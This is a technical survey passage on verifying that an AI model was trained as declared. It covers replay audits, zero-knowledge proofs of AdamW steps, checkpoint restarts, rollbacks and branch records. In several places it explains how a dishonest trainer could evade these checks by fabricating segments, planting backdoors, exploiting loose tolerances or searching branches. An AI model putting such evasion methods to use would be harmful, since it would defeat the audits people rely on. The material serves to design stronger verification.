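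| Share of the run fabricated | Highest predicted share to pass ten draws | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws picked a fabricated segment, which seems to have been mostly bad luck. In the other, the partly computed segment passed because the tolerance was loose.

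Checking one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for most of the detections. A verifier could therefore save much of this computing time by skipping the reference run, but would then need another way to set the tolerance.

SciCheck reveals the draws one epoch at a time, before the scientist has committed to the whole run. After the tenth and last draw, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can safely fabricate it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it. The number of checks then varies, but the scientist can't use past draws to predict future ones.

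Random checks work well against a prover who fabricates segments to save computation, because the prover has to fabricate many of them. But planting a backdoor or switching to another model may require altering only one segment. If the verifier replays k of K segments, chosen at random, it finds a single altered segment with probability k/K, which was between 1.5% and 12% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. For OPEN-1B's 810 segments, replaying 29 would give a 3.6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require replaying 770. Comparing the records on either side of a segment boundary takes almost no computation, so the verifier should do that at every boundary, however few segments it replays.

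Checking the largest updates can help with the remaining cases. Jia and colleagues imitated a thief who trains a new model briefly, jumps to the stolen weights and continues from there. Replaying 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump, but replaying the largest update in each epoch found it every time. A thief can try to hide the jump by using a very high learning rate to make other updates even larger, but a fixed schedule prevents this. The thief can also spread the jump over many segments, but that makes random checks more effective. If the jump took 81 of 810 segments, checking 29 random segments would catch it 95% of the time. These checks all assume that the record fixes the optimizer's moments.

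*OVIG* uses financial penalties to make up for a small sample. It models a run of one million steps, divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, that updates a single matrix of Qwen3-4B with 24.9 million parameters. A committee of five replays 25 of the intervals, which the paper estimates adds 14.3% to the computation. The provider stores 46 gibibytes of checkpoints, compared with 90.6 tebibytes if it saved every step. Including AdamW's moments would triple the 46 gibibytes to about 139.

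This audit still misses a single altered interval 95% of the time. The provider therefore pays a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit, and the designers calculate that $493 is enough for this task. But the deposit has to grow with what the provider could gain by cheating. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false rejection, their formula requires the deposit plus the payment for the job to exceed about 21 times that gain. If a backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, that sum would have to exceed $21 million.

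## Checking segments with zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike replay, a zero-knowledge proof keeps the model and the training data private, but making the proof takes thousands of times more computation than the training. Most published systems prove only plain gradient descent, so they have no optimizer state to carry from one segment to the next.

### What the proof of one AdamW step covers

Like the segment proofs described earlier, the proof of a single step links two public commitments, one to the training state before the step and one to the state after it. For AdamW, the prover has to show that:

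1. the old weights and both moments open the first commitment
2. the batch is the one that the program prescribes at this data position
3. the forward and backward passes on that batch give the gradient
4. the AdamW formulas lead from the old weights, the old moments and this gradient to the new weights and moments
5. the new weights and moments open the second commitment, and the counters have advanced correctly

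Programmers can easily leave out the commitment openings. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes tests of a reworked version of zkLLM, a prover for language model inference. The code did not tie the weights to the claim being proved, so a proof still passed after the testers altered the weights. A training prover with the same fault could let the trainer start every segment from any state.

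Most of the third item is matrix multiplication, which many systems prove with the sumcheck protocol. The protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, in each of which the prover sends a small polynomial and the verifier sends a random number. At the end, the verifier needs to check only one value of a polynomial that encodes the whole matrix, so the prover commits to that polynomial and opens it at a single point. Operations such as softmax don't fit this pattern, so the prover uses a lookup argument to show that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

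### Square roots and divisions in whole numbers

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime. To represent fractions, the prover multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 1,000, 0.9 becomes 900 and 0.2 becomes 200. Their product is 180,000, which contains the scale twice, so the prover must divide by 1,000 to get 180, the code for 0.18. The proof confirms the division by multiplying back:

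180,000 = 1,000 · Q + R, with −500 ≤ R < 500

The proof must enforce the limits on R, because otherwise a prover could claim that Q is 500 and R is −320,000, and the equation would still hold. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) checks the remainders in this way wherever its network rescales a value.

The moment updates take the same form. Let M and G be the whole numbers that represent m and the gradient, and let V represent v at the square of their scale. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the prover shows that

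9 · M_{t−1} + G_t = 10 · M_t + R, with −5 ≤ R < 5

999 · V_{t−1} + G_t² = 1,000 · V_t + R′, with −500 ≤ R′ < 500

To take the square root of V, the prover supplies a number s and shows that s² ≤ V < (s + 1)². If V is 12,000, only s = 109 passes, because 109² is 11,881 and 110² is 12,100. To divide a by b, the prover supplies q and r such that a = q · b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. The learning rate and the bias corrections depend only on the step count and the program, so the verifier can compute them directly. Altogether, each weight needs about eight range checks per step.

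The number format needs care because v is so small. Akgül and colleagues use β₂ = 0.95 and, by default, 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest positive number is about 0.00006. Starting from zero, v becomes 0.05 · g², which rounds back to zero unless the gradient g is at least 0.025. They clip the norm of the gradient to 1, so at most about 1,600 weights can have gradients that large in the same step. For every other weight, if v starts at zero, it stays there. Their ε, at 10⁻⁸, also rounds to zero, which would make AdamW divide by zero for those weights. With 20 binary digits, the threshold for g falls to 0.003, but ε still rounds to zero. A working implementation would need a finer format for both v and ε.

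The optimizer's update formula also has to be specified exactly. Akgül and colleagues' AdamW equation divides by √v̂ + ε, but the lookup table they describe contains 1/√(v̂ + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸ and v̂ = 10⁻¹⁰, the second version makes the update about ten times smaller.

### The proved run and the GPU's run

GPUs usually train in floating-point arithmetic, so a proof that uses whole numbers describes a slightly different computation. The two computations produce slightly different weights from the same starting state, and the replay experiments described earlier suggest that such differences grow as training continues.

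Akgül and colleagues let the trainer run PyTorch as usual and record fixed-point copies of the values for the proof. Each new weight passes the proof's check if it is within a tolerance of the value given by the update rule. The tolerance is the sum of a rounding allowance and the permitted softmax error, which is 0.003 by default. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an AdamW step typically moves a weight by 0.0001 or less. If an implementer applied the rule as written, a prover could shift every weight by 30 times that amount at every step, in any direction, and could move a weight by 1 after 334 steps.

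It is safer to define the training program as the integer computation and accept only exact results. The trainer can still try out settings in floating point, but has to recompute the run in integers, commit to that run's states and release its final weights.

Each segment must start from the exact state in which the previous proof ended. If the prover instead rounded the GPU's floating-point state at each boundary and started from that, the rounded state would differ from the proved end state, and the two commitments would not match. A verifier who ignored small mismatches would let the prover make an unproved change to the state at every boundary.

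The trainer therefore has to carry out the whole-number run in order, although many machines can produce the proofs in parallel afterwards. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters took 253 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens. About 40 seconds of that (16%) went into recomputing the model in the proof's arithmetic, while the ordinary GPU step took about 0.02 seconds. At 40 seconds per step, the sequential part of a 1,000-step run would take about 11 hours. Software that computed only the state at each step, without saving every intermediate value for the proof, should be faster.

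Training directly in whole numbers that GPUs can multiply quickly would remove the mismatch. If every sum stayed below the prime modulus, the GPU would compute exactly the values that the proof needs. One prover has converted small language models to 12-bit whole numbers with little change in their outputs, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists as an open question whether such formats are accurate enough for training.

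### Systems that prove gradient descent

Kaizen, built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves gradient descent on small batches. After each step, the prover publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that covers the entire run so far. Each proof incorporates the previous one, so for any number of steps, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and the verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, so a run is easy to extend.

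Each step took 22 minutes to prove for VGG-11, with 10 million parameters and batches of 16. That was 43 times faster than a general-purpose recursive proof, but slower than the 15 minutes Liang and colleagues cite for Kaizen. Plain gradient descent carries only the weights from one step to the next, so committing to them is enough.

Kaizen and similar systems prove only that the committed data and some random seed lead to the committed model. A prover who picks the seed can therefore still search for a favourable one, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*.

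Li and Fan's SUMMER also merges the proofs of successive steps, but for recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and pass a hidden state forward. On a character-level model with 12 million parameters, the prover needed 70.1 seconds per step. The proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to verify. The paper's abstract mentions parameter updates but names no optimizer, so a user would need to confirm which values the commitments contain. Recurrent networks can also add to the training state, because trainers often cut a long text into chunks and start each chunk with the hidden state left by the previous one. The record at a boundary between such chunks must include that hidden state.

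In zkDL, the prover and verifier agree before training on the optimizer, the learning rates and the number of steps. The prover commits to the data and, at every step, to the old weights, the gradients and the new weights. Because these commitments fix the inputs and outputs of each operation, the prover can stack similar operations from different layers and steps in any order and prove them together. Sun and colleagues proved each step in less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64.

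When a proof does not enforce the order of the steps, the commitments have to enforce it. The new weights of step 5 and the old weights of step 6 must be the same committed entry, and in an extension to AdamW the same would apply to both moments, m and v. zkDL's commitments would help with part of the AdamW check, because anyone can combine commitments to two lists of numbers into a commitment to their sums. A verifier could use this to check the update of m, except for the rounding, because that update only scales and adds. The update of v squares the gradient, so it would need a separate proof.

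Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove LoRA fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They later renamed the system VeriLoRA. The base weights stay fixed, and the trainer updates two small matrices, A and B, called adapters, whose product is added to a base matrix. The update is plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate:

A_{t+1} = A_t − η · ∂L/∂A_t and B_{t+1} = B_t − η · ∂L/∂B_t

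where L is the loss. The adapters are therefore the only values that pass from step to step. The prover samples each batch before the proved part of the step begins, and the protocol includes no proof that the examples belong to a committed dataset. A valid proof thus shows that some data produced the update, but not that the declared data did.

A verifier also has to check that the proved formulas are correct. In a transformer, each layer adds the output of its feed-forward block to that block's input, so part of the gradient bypasses the block. The formula that Liao and colleagues print for the gradient at the attention output omits this part. A prover could produce a valid proof for that formula without having performed standard LoRA training. Liao and colleagues have published their code, so a verifier can check which formula it uses.

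### AdamW in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues' Verifiable Fine-Tuning includes AdamW. It links commitments to AdamW's moments in a chain separate from the model digests (short hashes) that connect the step proofs. The prover merges the step proofs into one proof per epoch, then the epoch proofs into a final proof.

The merging procedure leaves out the optimizer's moments, so epoch boundaries have the same gap as step boundaries. An epoch proof covers the model digests at the start and end of the epoch, the limits on how many examples of each category the trainer may use, and the correctness of the merging. The separate chain of moment commitments would expose a mismatch, but the final proof's public values don't include that chain.

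The first moments are also free, as noted earlier, because the formal claim requires only that some sequence of moments satisfies the AdamW equations.

Both gaps are easy to close. The digest at each boundary should cover the adapters, both optimizer moments and the step count, and the proof of the first step should confirm that the moments are zero. The prover already commits to the moments at every step, so these checks would add little work. Akgül and colleagues report that proofs failed immediately when they altered the learning rate or β₂, but they do not report altering the moments.

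The design offers two ways to choose batches. In public mode, a shared seed and the step number determine each batch, so the verifier can recompute it. In private mode, the indices stay hidden, and the prover shows only that each example belongs to the committed dataset. The prover can still choose and repeat examples unless the proof also derives every index from a key the prover could not choose. Category limits, such as a cap on medical examples per epoch, don't solve this problem. Private mode adds about 6% to the proving time.

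Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds of proving time per step for rank-8 adapters and texts of 2,048 tokens, on a server with two to four GPUs. They report that verifying the final proof takes 181 milliseconds. These figures are hard to assess. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the size of the model as not reported. The same paper measured 253 seconds for a VeriLoRA step on a single text of that length, whereas Akgül and colleagues used batches of 64. Their category limits add up to 15,600 examples per epoch, but they report epochs of 10,000 steps, which would use 640,000. They say they publish Dockerfiles and checking scripts but give no address in that passage, and their system, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, isn't among the six provers with public code that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* tested. It is best treated as a design until others can run it.

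| System | Optimizer proved | Committed values that link the steps | Choice of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | gradient descent | weights | committed data and a random seed |
| SUMMER, Li and Fan | not named in the abstract | model | committed data |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | agreed in advance | weights; gradients also committed | committed data |
| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | gradient descent, fixed rate | adapters | by the prover, without proof of membership |
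| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | AdamW | model digest; moments in a separate chain | public seed, or hidden indices with proof of membership |

### What the full state costs

With AdamW, a boundary record has to cover three values per parameter instead of one. Ordinary hashing can easily handle this, taking about 15 seconds for a checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model with its moments. But to use such a hash in a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would have to prove the hashing as well. Common hash functions shuffle individual bits, which takes many operations to express in the whole-number arithmetic these proofs use. Akgül and colleagues therefore suggest hash functions such as Poseidon, which cryptographers designed for these proofs.

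A polynomial commitment avoids proving a hash of the whole state, because the prover opens it at only one point, but it takes longer to create. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites 463 seconds on a powerful server processor for committing to 2²⁸ values (about 268 million) and proving one opening. If the time grows in proportion to the number of values, the costs per boundary are:

| What the record covers | Number of values | Time |
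|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 3.4 hours |
| The same weights and both moments | 21 billion | 10 hours |
| Rank-8 adapters for one matrix in each of 32 layers, with moments | 6.3 million | 11 seconds |

Faster hardware would shorten all three times, but adapters would keep their advantage of more than a thousandfold. The prover can commit to the fixed base weights once and reuse the commitment at every step, but must still open it each time. In the VeriLoRA measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model, this took about 11.5 seconds per step at every text length. The time to open intermediate values grew from 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens to 54.6 seconds for 2,048.

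The type of commitment also affects proof size and the time needed to prove and verify. On one transformer block, replacing elliptic-curve commitments with a hash-based one reduced proving time from about 14 seconds to 9.3 and verification time from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but increased the proof size from about 0.9 megabytes to 6.6. The two versions also used different number systems, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

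To allow both replay and zero-knowledge proofs, a developer may publish an ordinary hash and a polynomial commitment at each segment boundary. Someone then has to confirm that both were computed from the same state. A replay auditor, who already receives the state, can do this by recomputing both.

Adding AdamW to a LoRA proof should take little extra computation, so computation is a poor reason to leave out the optimizer's moments. The 2.1 million adapter parameters in the table would need about 17 million range checks per step. By comparison, proving attention for a single text of 2,048 tokens involves about 4.3 billion softmax values in a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads. If the trainer updated all 7 billion weights, the optimizer would need about 56 billion checks, though a large batch would spread them over many texts.

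The forward and backward passes are the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports these proving times for one VeriLoRA step on a single text:

| Model size | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 38 s | 76 s | 253 s |
| 13 billion parameters | 45 s | 95 s | 327 s |

For the smaller model, proving took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the training step. The longest proof for the larger model used 56 gigabytes of GPU memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. One GPU would take about three days to prove a 1,000-step run of the smaller model with one 2,048-token text per step, and about six months with 64 texts per step. The prover could shorten this by dividing the work among several GPUs.

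Proving a pretraining run is much less feasible. If the slowdown of 11,100 applied to the OPEN-1B run, proving it would occupy the same 48 GPUs for about 840 years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent analyses of AI governance consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but currently impractical for the largest models.

### Proving a property of the final model

Some researchers avoid this work by proving something about the finished model instead of the training steps that produced it. The prover then needs no boundary records or optimizer state, and the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of steps.

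Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its training data. Their method applies when the loss is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. They also require regularization, a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖w‖² that discourages large weights w. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so the gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The gradient is zero at the minimum w*, and therefore

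‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

If λ is 0.25 and the gradient at the final weights has length 0.001, the weights are at most 0.004 from the optimum. The prover can establish this without knowing where the optimum is. To account for rounding, the proof keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value and uses the less favourable one. Rounding can then make the proved distance larger than the real one, but never smaller.

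The random seed doesn't matter, because any seed that leads close to the optimum gives nearly the same model. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds and compared them with a reference model. Without the new test, a prover could choose a seed that flipped up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions (those with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55). Models that passed the test preserved nearly all of the optimal model's confident predictions. The statement to be proved was also smaller than one covering the whole training process, by up to 246 times in one type of proof system and up to 5 times in another.

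Forged moments are harmless under this test. In the one-weight example, a buffer of 7.2 took the weight straight to the minimum. That weight would correctly pass, because the proof establishes only that the weight is close to the optimum. But the method doesn't apply to ordinary language-model training, whose loss is not convex. Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. They note that researchers have found convex formulations for some neural networks.

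Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves a committed model's score on texts that the auditor picks after the commitment. It works with language models because it doesn't prove anything about an optimum. Before the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses a measure, such as average loss, and a range of acceptable results. The auditor can also ask for a comparison with an earlier committed checkpoint, or for the score on a set of requests that the model should refuse.

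For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of separate operations, not from a complete proof. Proving a test of the 13-billion-parameter model on one text seems to take about as long as proving one LoRA step, whereas a proof of training must cover thousands of steps. A reliable average requires many texts, and an audit of this model on 100 texts would take nearly four hours if they were proved one by one.

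The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor must also check that this copy matches the model the developer uses. A good score also does not establish how the model was trained. A model could pass even if it was stolen, trained on undeclared data, or given a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the auditor's texts.

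## Restarts, rollbacks and changes made during a run

Large training runs stop every few hours or days because hardware fails or engineers want to change something. After each stop, the trainer loads an earlier checkpoint and repeats some steps, so several versions of the same steps may exist. The boundary records must show which version led to the released model.

### How often large runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run stopped 466 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned only 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or data. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

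*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures from two runs on 9,600 GPUs. The company's recovery system resolved 175 incidents in three months on a dense model, including 20 deliberate stops to change code or data. On a mixture-of-experts model, it resolved 125 incidents in one month, including 31 such stops.

Smaller jobs stop less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, counts 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training on a 504-GPU cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure for a job with 1,024 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which assumes that each network link fails only once in five years.

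| Run | GPUs | Average time between stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 56 hours |
| Meta job cited in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | about 12 hours |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | about 6 hours |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 2.8 hours |
| Estimate in *MCCL*, network links only | 100,000 | under half an hour (to first failure) |

### One failure, step by step

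Suppose the trainer saved a checkpoint at step 20,000 and a GPU fails at step 20,180.

1. The whole job stops, because every update needs gradients from all the machines.
2. The scheduler replaces the broken machine, and all machines load the checkpoint from step 20,000.
3. The data loader and the random number generators return to their states at step 20,000.
4. The trainer repeats steps 20,001 to 20,180 and then continues.

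On Lablup's cluster, a failure wiped out 0.98 hours of completed training on average, and reloading took another 33 minutes. The operators saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of the run. Under a standard formula, the best interval is √(2δM), where δ is the time needed to save and M is the average time between failures. With δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, this gives 45 minutes. ByteDance's system can copy the state to other machines' memory at every step, so a crash loses very little completed work. The copying slows training by less than 1%.

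Not all of these recovery checkpoints need a boundary record. A trainer might publish a record every 1,000 steps and save a private checkpoint every 50. If the arithmetic is exact, the steps repeated after a restart from a private checkpoint give the same bits and the segment ends in the same state, so the verifier doesn't need to know about the failure.

Without exact arithmetic, repeating the steps can give a different result, and the run then has two candidate histories. For example, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538. Five of them spiked there or within the next four steps, but the sixth did not. The developers don't explain the difference, but rounding is a likely cause.

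### One accepted successor

Every boundary record except the last should have exactly one accepted successor, so that it is clear which history counts. Suppose the trainer has published records R10, R11 and R12 and then decides to go back to R10. The next record, R11′, contains the hash of R10. The trainer also publishes a rollback entry marking R10 as the restart point and R11 and R12 as abandoned. A verifier who starts from the last record of the run and follows the hashes backwards will find only one path.

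Step numbers can't replace the hashes. After the repeated spikes, K2-Horizon's developers restarted from step 196,000, and the new branch passed the difficult point without trouble. If that branch saved its own checkpoint at step 199,500, two different states share that step number.

Developers sometimes continue two branches on purpose, for example to release two versions of a model. Each branch should then have its own run identifier and count as a separate chain that shares its beginning with the other.

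The prover may already have a proof for steps that the run then loses. That proof remains valid, because the declared steps do lead from the state in R10 to the state in R11. Its usefulness depends on what survives:

- If a copy of R11's state survives, perhaps on the machines that made the proof, training can continue from it.
- If no copy survives but the arithmetic is exact, repeating the steps gives the same state. The prover also needs the original salt to get the same commitment. Deriving every salt from one master secret and the step number ensures that a crash can't destroy it.
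- If the repeated steps give a different state, the commitment changes and the old proof no longer connects to the next segment. The prover has to mark the old record as abandoned and prove the new steps.

In a recursive system such as Kaizen, where each proof covers the whole run so far, the trainer must save the latest proof with the checkpoint, along with any private values needed to extend it.

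Since proving takes far more computation than training, a prover may prefer to wait to prove a segment until a rollback past it is unlikely. No rollback in the pretraining of K2-Horizon's largest model exceeded 4,217 steps, but one rollback of the 7-billion-parameter model was 22,124 steps, about 2% of its run.

### Faults that leave no error message

Some restarts seem to succeed but begin from the wrong state. A torn checkpoint contains weights from one step and optimizer state from another. This can happen when a crash interrupts saving, because many machines each write one part, or shard, of a large checkpoint. In the one-weight example, the weight after step 2 was 0.72 and the buffer was 1.8. If the checkpoint still holds the buffer from step 1, which was 1, the next weight is 0.558 instead of 0.486. A missing shard can do similar damage if the loading code fills the gap with zeros,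 which resets the moments for part of the model.

To prevent both faults, the machines can write their shards under temporary names and then add a manifest that lists each shard's step and hash. A checkpoint without a complete manifest is invalid. After loading, the trainer should hash the state again and compare the result with the boundary record, which would also reveal damage in storage.

*CropCop* took similar precautions because its training ran on Kaggle, where session limits could interrupt it. Its software wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and moved it into place only when it was complete. At startup it checked the fingerprints of the dataset and class list, and confirmed that no known duplicates were split between training and test data. It derived each image's augmentation from the seed, the epoch and the image's identifier, so a resumed session could reproduce the same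 augmented images.

Even so, outsiders could not replay all of CropCop's training. The surviving notebook for the reference model doesn't give AdamW's β and ε values explicitly. For the smaller model, the archive contains a fingerprint of the configuration but no complete readable record of the optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Since nobody can recover a configuration from its fingerprint, a prover has to keep the program itself as well as its hash.

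Moving a run to other machines can change the computation even if every file loads correctly. The load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of a model's experts, shifted when the developers of the language model Mellum 2 moved training to another cluster. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the shift to how the software accumulated the loss and reports no material effect on quality.

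Accumulating batches can change the measured balance between experts. Suppose one small batch sends all its tokens to expert A and another sends all its tokens to expert B. Each batch is as unbalanced as possible on its own, but together they are perfectly balanced. If the number of machines determines how the software groups the examples, it also affects the gradients, so the program should specify the group over which to compute the loss.

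Hardware can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions of the Llama 3 run that Meta attributed to silent data corruption, and Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two while training Gemini. Because machines combine their gradients, one bad value can spread to the whole model. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only about 70% of cases.

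When simpler checks fail, ByteDance's engineers find the faulty machine by replaying a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, they first form six groups of four consecutive machines. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when each number is divided by six. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails the first test and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails the second, machine 13 is the faulty one because it is the only machine in both groups.

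A corrupted step can make an honest prover fail an audit, because an exact replay leads to a different state and a zero-knowledge prover can't make a valid proof of the step. Verifiers can't simply excuse such steps, since a dishonest prover could describe a planted change as corruption. The trainer therefore has to return to the last boundary before the fault and discard everything after it. Replaying a sample of steps on other machines during the run may expose a machine that keeps making errors, but would probably miss a single wrong value.

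### A checkpoint assembled from several

LLMTailor, a tool built by Sun and colleagues, deliberately creates mixed checkpoints so that each save can include only some layers. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced total checkpoint storage from about 1,800 gigabytes to 420. To resume training, the tool copies each layer and its moments from whichever checkpoint has them, and takes the step count and learning rate from the newest one. The result appears to belong to that step, even though some layers are older and no uninterrupted run passed through this state.

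A verifier can't reliably detect the mixture from performance after resuming. The odd-and-even combination described earlier reached the same losses as the original run. In a more aggressive test, the trainer saved the first two and last two layers every time and the others less often. A Qwen model resumed from such a checkpoint scored 71.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 73.1% for the original, but a Llama model scored 62.1%, compared with 60.0% for its original.

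A verifier could accept a composite checkpoint as a separate, declared type of boundary, but not as a continuation. Each boundary record would then contain a Merkle tree with one entry per layer, covering that layer's weights and moments. The verifier could check that every layer of the composite matches an entry in an earlier record and that the combination follows a public rule. The program has to fix this rule in advance, because otherwise a prover could search the possible combinations for a favourable one. Llama-3.1-8B has 35 separable parts in LLMTailor, so even two complete checkpoints allow about 34 billion combinations.

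### Skipped batches and lowered learning rates

Engineers also roll runs back when nothing has broken. Google saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in 2022, according to *COPUS* (2026). *BloombergGPT* (2023) quotes the remedy, which was to restart about 100 steps before the spike and skip roughly 200 to 500 batches. Meta's logbook for its OPT model, from the same period, records similar instabilities, after which engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted.

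Developers now automate more of these decisions. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a monitor that ignores brief spikes and acts only when the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps and also exceeds a higher threshold. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) explains that the developers of the Ling language models skip an update affected by a spike, put its data back into later batches at random, and lower the learning rate if the spike persists. Llama 3's developers, however, saw few spikes and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

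It is unclear how much skipping helps. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested it by skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restoring an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later, which suggests that the cause lay in the weights and optimizer state rather than in particular batches. Spikes also recurred in K2-Horizon, a few hundred steps after the point reached by the rollback to step 196,000. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before an engineer got it past the difficult stretch by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint.

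### Recording a deliberate change

A skip or a new learning rate changes the training program, so the trainer should declare it in a signed and dated amendment, as for a change of schedule. Suppose a PaLM-style run spikes at step 50,000, and the trainer goes back to step 49,900 and skips 300 batches. The amendment would contain:

- the hash of the record at step 49,900, where the new branch begins
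- the hash of the last record on the abandoned branch
- the two counters at the restart, with 49,900 updates made and 50,200 batches drawn or skipped
- the reason, with the losses that showed the spike

The next update is then step 49,901 and uses batch 50,201. If the trainer plans to use the skipped data later, as in the Ling runs, the training state must also include the skipped examples and the key that determines where they re-enter the data order.

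A trainer can avoid most amendments by including the response to spikes in the program from the start. Under K2-V2's rule, a run that spikes at step t returns to step ⌊t/I⌋ · I, where I is the checkpoint interval. When K2-Horizon's monitor detects ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2, the run returns to the last checkpoint before the first such step. A verifier who recomputes the losses can check whether the rule applied and which checkpoint it required the run to return to.

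Actual rollbacks don't always follow the rule. One K2-Horizon excursion began at step 84,114. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, the rule gives step 84,000, but the run resumed from step 82,001. A rollback deeper than the rule specifies would need its own amendment. So would any new thresholds, which the developers have to adjust when the normal range of the loss changes.

With exact arithmetic, rolling back doesn't help unless something else changes. All forty attempts from the same checkpoint would have spiked in the same way, and so would a replay from a much earlier one. The rule therefore has to state what the trainer changes after a rollback, such as skipping a fixed number of batches.

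The decision can instead be part of every step. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes a controller that measures the effect of each update on a fixed probe, then accepts or reverses the update. The verifier can repeat the measurement, so no amendment is necessary. In the paper's tests, a simpler rule based on the training loss reacted late and often raised false alarms. However, the training was deliberately destabilized, so the results may not predict how the controller would perform in a long, ordinary run.

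Code changes are harder to plan. ByteDance's engineers kept improving their software during the two large runs, which raised efficiency to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial level, so a ban on such changes would sacrifice large efficiency gains. After an update, they sometimes go back a few steps and confirm that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. A prover could run the same check by comparing hashes of the complete state. If the program hash covers a precise description of the arithmetic rather than the code itself, a faster implementation with identical results needs no amendment.

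ByteDance delays less urgent updates until the next failure, or for at most 24 hours by default, so its engineers don't know in advance which step an update will be applied at. An amendment could allow this by naming the latest possible boundary, but a prover could then fake a failure to control when the update takes effect. Fixing the boundary in advance is safer for changes that affect the results.

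### Keeping the best branch

A prover who may discard branches can run several from the same segment boundary and keep the one that scores best. Each segment of the chosen branch is valid, so checking the segments does not reveal that there were other branches. This has the same effect as searching for a good seed, except that the prover can present each discarded branch as a crash or a loss spike.

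Honest developers also choose between branches. About 48 days into one BloombergGPT run, the validation loss had not improved for a week. The developers went back to step 115,500 and tried a lower learning rate in one branch and dropout in another. They later started another branch from the first one, with an even lower learning rate, and compared results on two validation sets and on benchmarks. This was reasonable engineering, and they published what they tried. If they had published only a final chain, readers could not have known how many alternatives there were.

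Discarding branches also makes a run look more stable than it was. In the first training phase of K2-Horizon's largest model, the accepted history contains 83 spike episodes, and another 184 occurred on branches that the developers later abandoned. They counted both, which is a good example for a public branch log to follow.

### What the remedies cost

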